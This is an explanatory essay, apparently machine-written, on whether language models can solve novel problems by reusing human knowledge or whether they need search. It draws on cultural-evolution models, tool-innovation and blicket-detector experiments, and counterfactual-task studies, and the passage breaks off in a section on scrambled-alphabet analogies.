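# Can AI systems that reuse human knowledge solve new problems without search?

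## The question and its terms

A cook who follows a recipe can bake a good loaf without knowing what yeast does. Other people found out, over many failed batches, how long to rest the dough and how hot to heat the oven, and the recipe records their results. If the same cook is given an unfamiliar root, with no label and nobody to ask, the recipe book is less help. The cook can treat the root like the nearest familiar thing and boil it like a potato, or cut it up, cook each piece a different way, taste them all and keep the method that worked.

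Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their competence from what people have already worked out and written down. Researchers disagree about which problems this knowledge is enough to solve. Some expect it to be insufficient for new problems, those nobody has shown the system how to solve. They think these problems require search, which means generating candidate answers, testing them and keeping what works.

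### What a language model learns from

A language model is a statistical model of text. Its developers collect an enormous amount of text, split it into words and pieces of words, and adjust the model's internal numbers, called *weights*, so that the model gives a high probability to the word that comes next. Mathematically, training maximizes the sum of log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) over the whole collection, where wₜ is the word at position t. To produce text, the software picks a word at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats.

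In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains that a prompt is a condition and the output is a sample of the text likely to follow it. Training also determines which different-looking contexts the model treats as alike. Shalizi calls this smoothing, and it is why a model can give a sensible reply to a question that appears nowhere in its training data.

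A model with only this training is a *base model*. Companies usually train it further, for instance by having people rate its outputs and adjusting its weights to make the preferred outputs more likely. A *reasoning model* has also been trained on problems, using reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before it answers.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) classes large models with writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have found out, and with markets and bureaucracies, which compress it. The paper argues that it is a mistake to see the models chiefly as intelligent agents. In an example it takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, a market price lets a buyer respond to the conditions of production without knowing any of them. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job-application letter likewise draws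 on thousands of earlier applicants. These technologies have little to pass on unless somebody makes discoveries, and the paper attributes that ability to humans and other animals, which act on a changing world and revise their models of it. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to be most accurate in situations common in the training data and least accurate in rare or "entirely novel" ones.

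The view goes back to work by the psychologist Alison Gopnik with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, who compared how children and language models imitate and innovate. Farrell, in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, explains the reasoning behind it, which is that a model has contact with text about the world, but trying something out in the world does not directly change the model. According to the John Templeton Foundation's account of one of her talks, Gopnik would change her mind if a system could explore the external world by itself and revise its beliefs based on what it found. Farrell also describes a structuralist reading of models as cultural technologies, which he associates with Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines*. This reading treats language as a system in its own right and distinguishes much less sharply between transmitting culture and discovering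 something.

Farrell and Shalizi restated the position in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They call it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and they explain the models' weakness on novelty statistically. Fitting a model to perform well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations to get better ones in common situations, and the model may not signal that a situation is unfamiliar. They add that language models are "not, in fact, optimizers", although optimisers set the weights during training.

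The argument is strongest for base models, which are trained only to match text. It applies less well to reasoning models, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer even if no person has reached it that way. How far smoothing extends depends on which contexts a model learns to treat as similar. The training objective does not determine this, so finding out requires experiments.

*Reuse* means answering by applying or recombining procedures learned from earlier solutions, mostly human ones. Shalizi describes what models have learned as the "formulas, templates, tropes and stereotypes" of human traditions. Combining procedures extends what reuse can do. For example, a cook who knows how to fry and how to handle bitter vegetables may make an edible dish from the strange root on the first attempt, without tasting along the way.

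### What counts as search

*Search* means generating several candidates, scoring them against a criterion, and keeping or revising them according to the score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a narrower version, in which a trained network counts as an optimiser if it internally looks through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. Good results alone do not show that a network searches in this way. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably although only its designer did any searching.

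Discussions of AI often treat four things as one, though they must be separated to assess the evidence. One is more computation in sequence. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of work for each word it produces, so a model that writes out a long multiplication line by line performs many more steps than one that must give the product immediately. It can also refer back to its intermediate results, which, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, gives a system more time to complete a calculation. But long multiplication follows a single procedure and doesn't involve comparing rival candidates.

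A search over hypotheses tries out possible descriptions of how something works and judges them by how well they fit the evidence. Someone who looks at 2, 6, 12, 20 and tries "double it and add two", which fails at the third number, and then "n × (n + 1)" is searching over hypotheses. So is software that writes hundreds of short programs and keeps the ones that reproduce a set of examples. This kind of search doesn't have to consider how actions would affect the world.

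For each move it considers, a chess engine works out the positions that could follow and scores them, then picks the move with the best prospects. This is an example of *outcome search*, also called planning, which is a search over actions or plans that scores each one by its predicted consequences.

Finally, *amortised search* stores the results of past search in a network's weights, so that an answer comes without searching again. The term comes from accounting, where a firm spreads one large cost over many years. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) illustrates the idea with a blotchy picture of a dalmatian, which most viewers cannot make out at first but recognise instantly every time once they have found it. The same paper describes an experiment in which people judged whether particular officers in a military hierarchy would defect to an enemy.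 When a small question came before a larger one that contained it, a person's answer to the first helped to predict their answer to the second (a correlation of 0.28). There was no significant correlation when the order was reversed, and in a follow-up experiment people were also faster when the small question came first. *Memory as a Computational Resource* (Dasgupta and Gershman, 2021) reviews wider behavioural and neural evidence that people reuse past computations. In machines, *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) reports a trained network that reached an approximate solution to one standard problem about 25,000 times faster than a method that solved it from scratch.

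Amortised search makes the contrast between reuse and search less clear than the example of the two cooks suggests. Farrell describes the tropes of human culture as the congealed product of experimentation with the world, and on that description a recipe book is a store of old searches. Machines can also do the earlier searching. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo, which estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human player would make the move. The paper traces the move to the program's training against itself. So a system that answers at once may depend on a great deal of earlier search, by people or by machines. The dispute is about whether a new problem requires fresh search when someone poses it.

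### What counts as novel

"Novel" is just as hard to define. It can mean that a problem is far from anything in the training data, as in Farrell and colleagues' prediction about accuracy. This distance is hard to measure because the data cover much of the public internet, and two problems with hardly a word in common can have the same solution. A workable standard is to call a problem novel if the training data contain neither its solution nor one that would need only small changes.

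It can also mean that one rule of a familiar task has changed, so that the memorised procedure now gives a wrong answer. Such a task is called a *counterfactual variant*. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) notes that people are close to optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a page. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest point next. Few would conclude from this that people cannot solve new problems. A failure on a variant shows that the old procedure did not carry over, but more evidence is needed to show why.

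The third meaning of "new" is that nobody has solved the problem. A system then can't copy the answer, but it can still reuse a known method. For example, probably nobody has ever added two particular forty-digit numbers picked at random, but any patient schoolchild could do it. An unsolved problem is informative mainly when capable people have tried to solve it and failed.

Chollet makes a related distinction between situations that are new only to a system and situations that are also new to its developers. A program can solve an intelligence-test item it has never seen because a programmer worked out the rule and coded it, but in that case the programmer did the solving. With language models, the millions of people whose writing went into the training data play roughly the same role as the programmer.

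Chollet's larger argument is that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can reach any level of skill at a fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Given unlimited recorded play, a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one on record could master any video game, yet it would hardly generalise at all. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account what it started with (its *priors*), how much practice it had (its *experience*), and how far the tasks depart from that practice (their *generalisation difficulty*). The formal version attributes skill to a "skill program" and intelligence to the system that generates it. The system learns during a training phase and then outputs a frozen program, which is tested without the system's help.

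He also grades generalisation as local, broad or extreme. A classifier trained on many cat photographs shows local generalisation when it recognises new ones. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would show broad generalisation. Extreme generalisation means handling tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. In 2019 he put deep learning, the family of methods that includes language models, at the local end. The ARC-AGI grid puzzles grew out of his definition of intelligence, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the approach risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle and calling it general intelligence. Even if the objection is right about the test, the distinction between having a skill and acquiring one still holds. The definition does not specify how a system becomes efficient, so it does not by itself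 favour search.

### The inference under test

The case that new problems need search often has this shape:

1. The system works by reuse.
2. The system fails on novel problems.
3. Adding search removes the failure.
4. So novel problems need search.

The premises are not enough to support the conclusion. Even if search removes a failure, other methods might remove it too. Premise 1 is also harder to establish than it looks, because a network might be searching internally in a way that its outputs do not show.

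Hubinger and colleagues do offer a theoretical reason to expect something like the conclusion. Suppose an environment contains N different situations, each of which needs its own way of acting. Training has a budget P of optimisation, counted as the number of times it can halve the range of possible policies. It can spend part of that budget, f(x), on producing a system that does x units of search for itself whenever a situation comes up. The remainder goes into tuning ready-made responses, and it has to cover all N situations. The optimisation that each situation receives is then

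(P − f(x)) / N + x.

As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not. Suppose P = 100 and f(x) = x². With two situations (N = 2), the best choice is x = 1, which yields 50.5, compared with 50 for a system that never searches. With a hundred situations (N = 100), the best choice is to put the whole budget into search, at x = 10, which yields 10, compared with 1 for a system that never searches.

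The formula depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs a completely distinct policy, and Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with questionable simplifications. If a thousand situations draw on the same dozen procedures in different combinations, tuning for one helps with the rest, and ready-made responses cover many more situations than the formula implies. People disagree about whether reuse will suffice mainly because they disagree about whether the problems they care about share procedures in this way.

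Premise 2 has a different weakness, which is that a system can fail on a novel problem for reasons unrelated to search. It may lack background knowledge that the problem assumes. Chollet lists what human infants seem to start with, such as the expectations that objects persist, that agents pursue goals, that small quantities can be added, and that things lie inside or outside one another. He warns that a system without these priors is at a critical disadvantage on human tasks. A system may also have trouble with the form of the input, as when a puzzle that people see as a coloured grid arrives as a string of digits, where cells that touched in the grid can be far apart. It may lose its findings between steps and so repeat an experiment it has already done. Or it may have too little computation for the length of the task.

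Experimenters can test each of these by supplying the missing fact, presenting the input differently, providing a notepad, or allowing more computation. But adding search tends to add some of these remedies too. A system that tries a hundred candidates does roughly a hundred times the computation of one that tries a single candidate, and it often gets feedback on each attempt. The cleanest comparison would give a second system the same computation and notes but not let it choose among candidates.

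The answer bears on whether highly capable AI must also pursue goals. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (November 2023), Nate Soares claimed that it would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for an AI to succeed at long, complicated tasks without acquiring more wants. He used "wants" to mean a pattern of behaviour in which a system brings about the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that this overstates the connection. If reuse is enough to solve new problems, AI could become highly capable without planning towards outcomes, and Soares's claim looks too strong. If new problems need search, that objection weakens, but only if the search is over outcomes. A program that searches for a proof by running a thousand candidates through a checker doesn't predict what will happen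 in the world if it prints one of them. Even when the search is over outcomes, Hubinger and colleagues, who assume for their own argument that search makes coherent objectives likely, concede that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for them.

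## Copying and inventing in people, and the comparison with language models

A rat that samples unfamiliar foods discovers some good ones but occasionally poisons itself, while a rat that copies its elders' diet runs less risk but never learns to eat anything they did not eat. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) uses this example to introduce a model of what copying depends on and how much of it a population can sustain when its environment keeps changing.

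### How much copying a population can afford

Rogers imagined a species with two types of members. Learners find out for themselves which behaviour suits the present environment, which takes time or effort or puts them in danger. Copiers avoid all of this by adopting the behaviour of some individual from the previous generation. The environment occasionally changes, and behaviour that used to work may stop working.

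Suppose that correct behaviour is worth 1 and outdated behaviour nothing, that learning costs 0.2 and always succeeds, and that the environment has a 0.1 chance of changing in each generation. A learner then ends up with 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, whatever the others do. A copier's result depends on how many members of the previous generation behaved correctly. Call that share q, and call the share of copiers x. All the learners are correct, and they make up 1 − x of the population. A copier is correct if the individual it copied was correct and the environment has not changed since, which has a probability of 0.9q. Once q has settled down, it satisfies q = (1 − x) + 0.9xq, and therefore

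q = (1 − x) / (1 − 0.9x).

This is a special case of a formula in *Model 18*, an online tutorial that rebuilds Rogers's model in code.

When copiers are rare, nearly everyone is correct and a copier gets about 0.9, more than the learner's 0.8, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more copiers copy other copiers, and their information gets older. At x = 0.56, the share of correct behaviour has fallen to 0.89, a copier gets 0.8, and the two types do equally well. If nine individuals in ten copied, only 53% would be correct and a copier would average 0.47. If everyone copied, q would be zero, because nobody would discover the new behaviour after the first change and everyone would keep copying the old one.

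At the balance point everyone averages 0.8, the same as if copying had never evolved. Biologists call this Rogers's paradox, because most people assume that culture made humans successful, yet in the model it doesn't benefit the average member of the species. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *The Evolution of Social Learning Strategies*, describe copiers as "information scroungers", who get information with little effort but risk it being out of date. Copying also needs a fairly stable environment. With the values above, if the environment changed more often than one generation in five, even the first copier would do worse than the learners around it.

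The paradox arises only if each individual must either always copy or always learn for itself. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed an individual that copies first and learns for itself only if the copied behaviour fails. With the same numbers as before, everyone in a population of these individuals has the correct behaviour by the end of each generation. Copying fails only when the environment has just changed, so each individual has to learn for itself one time in ten. Learning lowers its payoff by 0.2, so the average payoff is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. Enquist and colleagues found that this strategy always beats pure copying and typically beats pure learning. It also resists invasion by rival strategies unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very fast, or copying lowers the payoff much more than learning does. In the simulation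 in *Model 18*, where learning succeeds only half the time, these individuals take over almost the whole population.

The individual in Enquist's model reuses copied behaviour and searches only when that fails. This works because the model assumes the individual can tell when the copied behaviour has failed. Someone who eats the wrong mushroom usually finds out, but a language model that applies an old procedure where it doesn't work may get no feedback.

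*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell et al., 2010) describes a computer tournament between programs that decided, round by round, whether to try something new, observe another individual, or use a behaviour they already had, while the payoffs kept changing. The winning program did nearly all its learning by observation. Heavy copying did well even when it took no less effort than learning alone, because individuals tended to perform the best behaviour they knew, and their copiers benefited from that selection. Training on published text probably has a similar advantage, since people more often write up methods that worked than methods that didn't.

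### Improvement with and without understanding

None of these models specifies how a learner finds the right behaviour, only that learning carries a penalty. Copying eventually fails unless somebody supplies new information, but people could supply it by trying things at random and keeping whatever worked. So the models don't establish that inventors need to understand anything.

Derex and colleagues (2019) tested this on a physical tool in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. Participants adjusted the positions of weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. They worked in chains, and each person could see the last configurations the previous person had tried and how fast the wheel rolled with each. The wheels got faster from one person to the next. The experimenters measured understanding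 by asking participants to predict which of two wheels would roll faster, and these predictions did not improve along the chain. In another version, participants could pass on a theory of how the wheel worked, but this made no noticeable difference to the pace of improvement. Most of the theories covered only one of the physical factors that mattered, and people who inherited such a theory explored less widely.

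This was search with very little understanding, and it worked. The wheel is an easy case for search, though, because it has only a few parts to adjust and every attempt immediately produces a speed. Most practical problems have far more candidate solutions than anyone could try.

Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, gave 1,243 people a task with many more candidates to try. Players began with six basic items, such as a stone and a branch, and combined up to three at a time. A few combinations produced a new item, such as a stone axe, that could be used in further combinations. A player with ten items had 285 combinations to choose from. Some participants saw pictures of the items and others saw abstract symbols, but the same combinations worked in both conditions. People played alone or in groups of six who could see one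 another's discoveries.

Individuals working with pictures made more discoveries than simulated players that combined items at random, but those working with symbols did no better than the random players. Groups with symbols also did no better than groups of random players, and their members gained less from being in a group than the random players did. The group comparison is slightly uneven because the experimenters set the random players to copy at a fixed rate.

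Participants who saw pictures also tried fewer distinct combinations, and after a success they tended to try something similar in meaning. They favoured pairs of unlike things, which makes sense if an axe needs both a cutting edge and a handle. Participants without pictures relied more on how the symbols looked, what they had used recently and what they had not yet tried.

Both conditions allowed the same attempts and gave the same feedback, so the ability to test candidates cannot explain the difference. People used their knowledge of what things are for to choose which candidates to test. This knowledge was bound to help because the recipes mostly follow everyday sense. If the recipes had contradicted everyday sense, the pictures might well have made the task harder. The experiment therefore measures how much less people search when their existing knowledge fits the new problem.

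Yaman and colleagues also simulated populations whose members learned which items play similar roles. Populations whose members could both learn these similarities and copy the most successful individual accumulated about twice as many different items as populations whose members could only copy. Each copied recipe was another example to learn the similarities from, so copying made invention more efficient. The similarities that evolved in the simulation correlated at 0.65 with those in Sentence-BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of text. So a model that learns from text has much of the knowledge that narrowed people's search in the experiment, but this correlation doesn't show whether the model can put that knowledge to a new use.

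### Familiar objects with unfamiliar uses

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, ran one of the first tests of this. They expected a cultural technology to be good at passing on associations between things and worse at inventing. In their task, a person or model has to achieve a goal without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. The choices are a ruler, a teapot and a stove. Rulers and compasses often appear together in pencil cases and in text, but the teapot is the useful choice because it has a round bottom to trace. In the imitation version of the task, the person or model instead picks the object that goes best with the compass, and the right answer is the ruler.

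On the imitation questions, people scored 84.9% and GPT-4 scored 83.3%. On the innovation questions, children scored 85.2% and adults 95.7%, while GPT-4 scored 75.9% and the older GPT-3.5 scored 58.9%. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from text "may not be sufficient to achieve tool innovation".

The figures come from Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), who restate them in *Reasoning about Affordances* and interpret them differently. GPT-4 scored 9.3 points below the children, but the children scored 10.5 points below the adults, and nobody took that as a sign that children struggle to innovate. Choosing at random among three objects would score about 33%, so GPT-4 was picking up much of what mattered. The pattern still fits the prediction of Yiu and colleagues in one respect, since the model did about as well as people on association but worse than them on the unusual use.

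Gjerde and colleagues then wrote twenty harder questions, all new so that they couldn't have appeared in a model's training data. Each offered four objects, and two of the wrong ones were associated with the missing tool. In the first experiment, GPT-4o had to give only its choice and scored about 12 percentage points below a group of 100 people. When the prompt told it to evaluate each object separately before choosing, it scored 85%, less than one point below them.

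The written evaluations show what changed between model generations. One question asked for a way to transport water without a glass, and the right answer was a swimming cap. GPT-3.5's objection to the cap was that it keeps water out. GPT-4o's reasoning was that a material that keeps water out will also keep it in if the cap is turned over. GPT-4o answered this question correctly 100% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-3.5. When the right answer was a wig as a substitute for a broom, GPT-4o was correct 100% of the time and GPT-3.5 was correct 0% of the time.

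Both models did badly when asked how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. The correct answer was a ruler, which 80% of people chose, but the models rejected it as not sharp enough and mostly chose a peeler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that, without handling objects, it may be hard to learn how easily a thin, hard edge goes through a soft vegetable. If so, the models lacked background knowledge that they could not have gained by comparing the same four objects for longer.

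Their second experiment added a version with nine objects and another that replaced the names of the four objects with pictures. The scores below come from a prompt with an open question and no instruction to go through the objects one at a time.

| | Four objects | Nine objects | Four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | 79.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 71.0% | 83.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 65.3% | 47.3% |
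| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0% | 32.3% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 35.3% | not tested |

The extra wrong answers lowered GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores about as much as people's. Pictures made little difference to people or GPT-4o but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 28 points, even though the objects and reasoning were the same. Someone who tested only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only with pictures, might have concluded that it could not innovate, when much of its trouble came from the form of the input.

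The prompt to evaluate each object looks like a small search, but it also lets the model write more, and so use more computation. The two experiments together partly separate these effects. GPT-4o scored about 74% when it could only name an object, 81.3% when it could answer an open question at any length, and 86.0% when the prompt asked for separate evaluations. More than half of the gain therefore came with the freedom to write, although a model with this freedom may compare the options without being told to.

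All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the limits of current models. To solve the task, a model needs to know that swimming caps are waterproof and that water needs a container, and both facts are in the training data. It also has to ignore the usual association and recombine the facts for a purpose that few people have written about. This is still reuse, because the task doesn't require a model to discover a fact that nobody has recorded. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o means that models can solve more of these problems through reuse than the first results suggested.

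### The blicket detector

Developmental psychologists use a task that can't be solved from prior knowledge alone. A *blicket detector* is a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The experimenter decides which objects are blickets and what rule the machine follows. Under an OR rule, any blicket turns it on, while under an AND rule, all the blickets have to be on it together. If objects A and B each do nothing alone but light the machine together, that is strong evidence for an AND rule, although the other objects still need checking. People can't know which objects are blickets until they have seen some results, however much they have read about machines.

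An *overhypothesis* is a belief about the type of rule rather than about particular objects. It narrows the search considerably. Someone convinced that every such machine follows an OR rule will try A and B separately and rule both out.

In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) let children play with an on-screen version of the detector. On machines with an OR rule, children who had seen examples of both rule types beforehand tried an average of 5.4 different combinations, compared with 3.7 for children who had not. Both groups first saw the detector light up after about 12 seconds but kept playing for around three minutes, so they were evidently not just trying to switch it on.

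Early language models did poorly on written versions. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022) described a striped machine, a dotted machine and a new checkered one, and asked which of the first two the new one resembled. In some versions, the examples didn't show clearly how the first two machines worked, so the correct response was to be unsure. According to a summary in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), the language models GPT-3 and PaLM could not work out the causal structure from observations alone.

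GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned the task into a text game in which models had to gather the evidence themselves. At each step, for up to 32 steps, a model could put one object on the machine or take one off. It then had to answer whether each object was a blicket. The software gave the model the full history of its actions and their results, so the model could not fail merely by losing track of what it had tried. The easy version had four objects and the hard version had eight, with two blickets in each.

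For comparison, GX-Chen and colleagues wrote a program that keeps a list of every possible combination of blickets and rule, and always takes the action expected to give the most information. With eight objects and two rules, the list has 2⁹ = 512 entries. The program found the answer every time and needed about as many steps for AND rules as for OR rules. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek's reasoning model, did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse on AND than on OR. Changing the prompt did not remove the gap. Some models ruled out possibilities more slowly than a player that acted at random.

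To separate poor choice of experiments from poor reasoning about the results, GX-Chen and colleagues also gave the models a record of good experiments, chosen by the program, and asked only for the conclusion. On AND rules, every model improved, so poor choice of experiments had been part of the problem. But only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score. The others, including GPT-4o, still drew wrong conclusions from evidence that was consistent with only one possibility.

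Adults also prefer OR rules. When earlier evidence points to an AND rule, four-year-olds tend to accept it, but adults still lean towards OR. The models resembled the adults, and GX-Chen and colleagues propose that they picked up the habit from text that adults wrote. If so, reusing human knowledge hurt the models here, because the expectation they inherited fits most everyday machines but not this one. However, models do not take on every adult habit of causal reasoning. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than twenty models with people on questions about two causes that share an effect. For example, if the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, but people typically lower their estimate of rain too little. Most of the models did not share this weakness and reasoned more strictly by rule than people did.

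GX-Chen and colleagues then added a search over hypotheses. The software prompts the model to write several different hypotheses as short programs, such as one that returns "on" if objects 0 and 7 are both present. It removes duplicates and treats the remaining programs as equally likely. The model then chooses an action that should eliminate as many of them as possible, and the software runs each program and discards those whose output doesn't match the result. The cycle repeats.

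The model explored and answered better when it started with enough different hypotheses, and it did as well on AND rules as on OR rules. GX-Chen and colleagues tried starting sets of 16, 32, 64 and 96 hypotheses. Eight objects can form 28 pairs, and each pair can follow an AND or an OR rule, so there are 56 rules with exactly two blickets. Only the sets of 64 and 96 could hold all of them, which may partly explain why size mattered.

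This is some of the most direct evidence in this literature that adding search removes a failure on a novel problem. It also suggests that the failure came from how the model weighed the candidate rules. Through reuse, the model wrote all the candidates itself, including the AND rules, but it tended to give too little weight to the right idea until the software forced it to give every candidate the same chance.

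However, the procedure adds more than selection. It also calls the model more often, keeps an explicit list of the remaining hypotheses, and has a computer check each one without error. GX-Chen and colleagues did not compare it with a system that had the same computation and list but no elimination. Across models and prompts, longer answers in the question stage went with lower accuracy, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that the models just needed more reasoning. But this is only a correlation, and a model may write more because it is already failing at the task.

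### A retest with a newer model

Alderete and colleagues repeated the task in April 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from late 2025. Given only a description of the task, the model correctly identified the blickets and the type of rule in every standard trial, for both AND and OR rules, without an added procedure for sampling hypotheses.

Their version was easier in some ways. It used three to five objects, where GX-Chen and colleagues had used up to eight, and it allowed 50 or 75 actions instead of 32. More importantly, the instructions told the model that the rule was either AND or OR. This gave the model the hypothesis that earlier models had neglected, much as the children in the better-informed group had seen both kinds of machine, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the model itself. The result does rule out the idea that language models are inherently unable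 to handle AND rules.

The model also used search. It placed objects, watched the machine and revised its answer, so it was searching over hypotheses and using the machine's responses to score them. Unlike in the 2025 experiment, the model ran the search itself. It may well have learned how to do so from text, since school science books explain that you should change one thing at a time and then try combinations. A system can reuse a search method like any other procedure, but it may still need to run a new search to solve a new problem.

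Alderete and colleagues at the company Amigo AI focused mainly on a harder version. The machine starts with an AND rule, such as requiring A and B together. After the model has lit it up a set number of times, usually three, the rule changes without notice, for instance so that C alone is enough. The instructions never mention that this can happen. The model has to notice that a rule it has confirmed several times no longer holds, and start again.

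They compared the plain model with two versions that had extra software around it. One version takes the model through stages: testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating the hypotheses, and verifying. The other adds monitors, which use a smaller model to check for signs of trouble and insert a new stage when they find any. One monitor checks whether the model has found a rule that worked for several trials and then stopped working.

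The plain model was right in 87.3% of 110 trials, and the version with monitors in 89.1%. Most of the plain model's errors came from unlucky timing rather than poor reasoning. In 12 trials it answered straight after the activation that triggered the change, so it described the old rule before it could have seen any evidence of the new one. In the 81 trials where it saw at least one result after the change, it got the new rule right 79 times, or 97.5%. Alderete and colleagues open their paper by saying that current AI agents lack the capacity to revise their set of hypotheses when the evidence requires it. On this version of the task, their figures for the plain model look better than that. They only adopted the measure that excludes unlucky timing after seeing the problem in an early run, but it is a sensible correction.

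The extra software mattered more when the new rule was harder. When the rule needed three objects together, the plain model scored 80% in a small run and the version with monitors scored 100%. In a larger run of 200 trials, 94% of the gain in accuracy came from the staged procedure, which is a written reminder to experiment systematically. The monitors mainly stopped the model from answering too soon.

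The monitors are a weaker test of invention than they look. The designers had anticipated that the rule might change, that the order of objects might matter, and that the machine might work only some of the time, and they wrote all three possibilities into one monitor. Chollet's warning about programmers applies here, because the people who listed the possible surprises did part of the solving. But the list did not always help. When the correct objects lit the machine only 70% of the time, the version with a monitor for that situation did about as well as the other two, and all three were right in 73% to 77% of trials.

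## Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Alderete and colleagues changed the blicket detector's rule without telling the model. In most experiments with changed rules, however, the experimenter picks a task that models already do well, changes one of its conventions, states the change in the prompt, and compares the scores on the two versions. If both versions are equally hard for someone who understands the task, a lower score on the changed version means that the model was relying on something that works only in the familiar one.

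The sum 27 + 65 is 92 in base 10 but 103 in base 9. In base 10, 7 and 5 make twelve, so you write 2 and carry 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine, so you write 9. In base 9, the columns stand for ones, nines and eighty-ones, and there is no digit 9. The 7 and 5 still make twelve, but twelve is one nine and three ones, so you write 3 and carry 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine, which you write as 10.

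A system that has memorised sums, or the habit of carrying at ten, answers 92, which isn't a valid number in base 9. One that only partly adapts, carrying at ten in the first column and at nine in the second, answers 102. The method is the same in both bases except for the point at which you carry. Like long multiplication, it involves no search.

### Eleven tasks from 2023

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) applied this design to eleven tasks and four language models of the time. A model could fail a variant because it had ignored the instruction, so they paired each variant with a much easier question to check for this. For base 9, the model had to give the next whole number after a given one. The correct answer after 18 is 20, because base 9 has no digit 9.

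The table shows how GPT-4, the best of the four models, scored on six of the tasks when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | What changed | Usual version | Changed version | Check question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output | Positions in a list start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
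| Drawing conclusions from premises | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Giving the coordinates of objects | East and west trade places | 98.0% | 23.0% | 100% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops trade places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | The rule for one attribute is reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

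GPT-4 usually passed the check, so it had mostly understood the changed rule. The chess result is worse than it looks, because guessing would score 50%.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can make two versions of a task exactly equal in difficulty, since even sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. But difficulty doesn't explain why GPT-4 did better in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74.0%) than in base 9 or base 11 (56.5%), which are closer to base 10. Text about bases 8 and 16 is much more common because programmers use them. Familiarity may also explain why, in the coordinate task, GPT-4 scored 71% when north and south were swapped but 23% when east and west were, because some graphics software measures height downwards from the top of the screen.

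GPT-4 still scored above chance on most of the variants, and models that did better on the usual version of a task generally did better on the changed version too. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models were reasoning as well as reciting.

Wu and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting worked examples in the prompt. With sixteen examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, while its accuracy in base 10 stayed near 100%. They emphasise the remaining gap, since the gains were levelling off. For the question of search, the size of the improvement matters more, because the examples only gave the model a procedure to follow, and this removed most of the errors.

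### The dispute over scrambled alphabets

A letter-string analogy shows one string changing, such as *a b c d* becoming *a b c e*, and asks for the same change to another string, such as *i j k l*. Most people answer *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. In 2023, three researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported that GPT-3 solved these analogies better on average than a group of undergraduates, and they concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

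Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the test with made-up alphabets. Suppose *e* and *m* swap places, so that *m* follows *d* and *e* follows *l*. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c m*, then *i j k l* should become *i j k e*. A solver that reverts to the ordinary alphabet would answer *i j k m*. Other versions rearranged up to twenty letters or replaced the letters with symbols such as punctuation marks.

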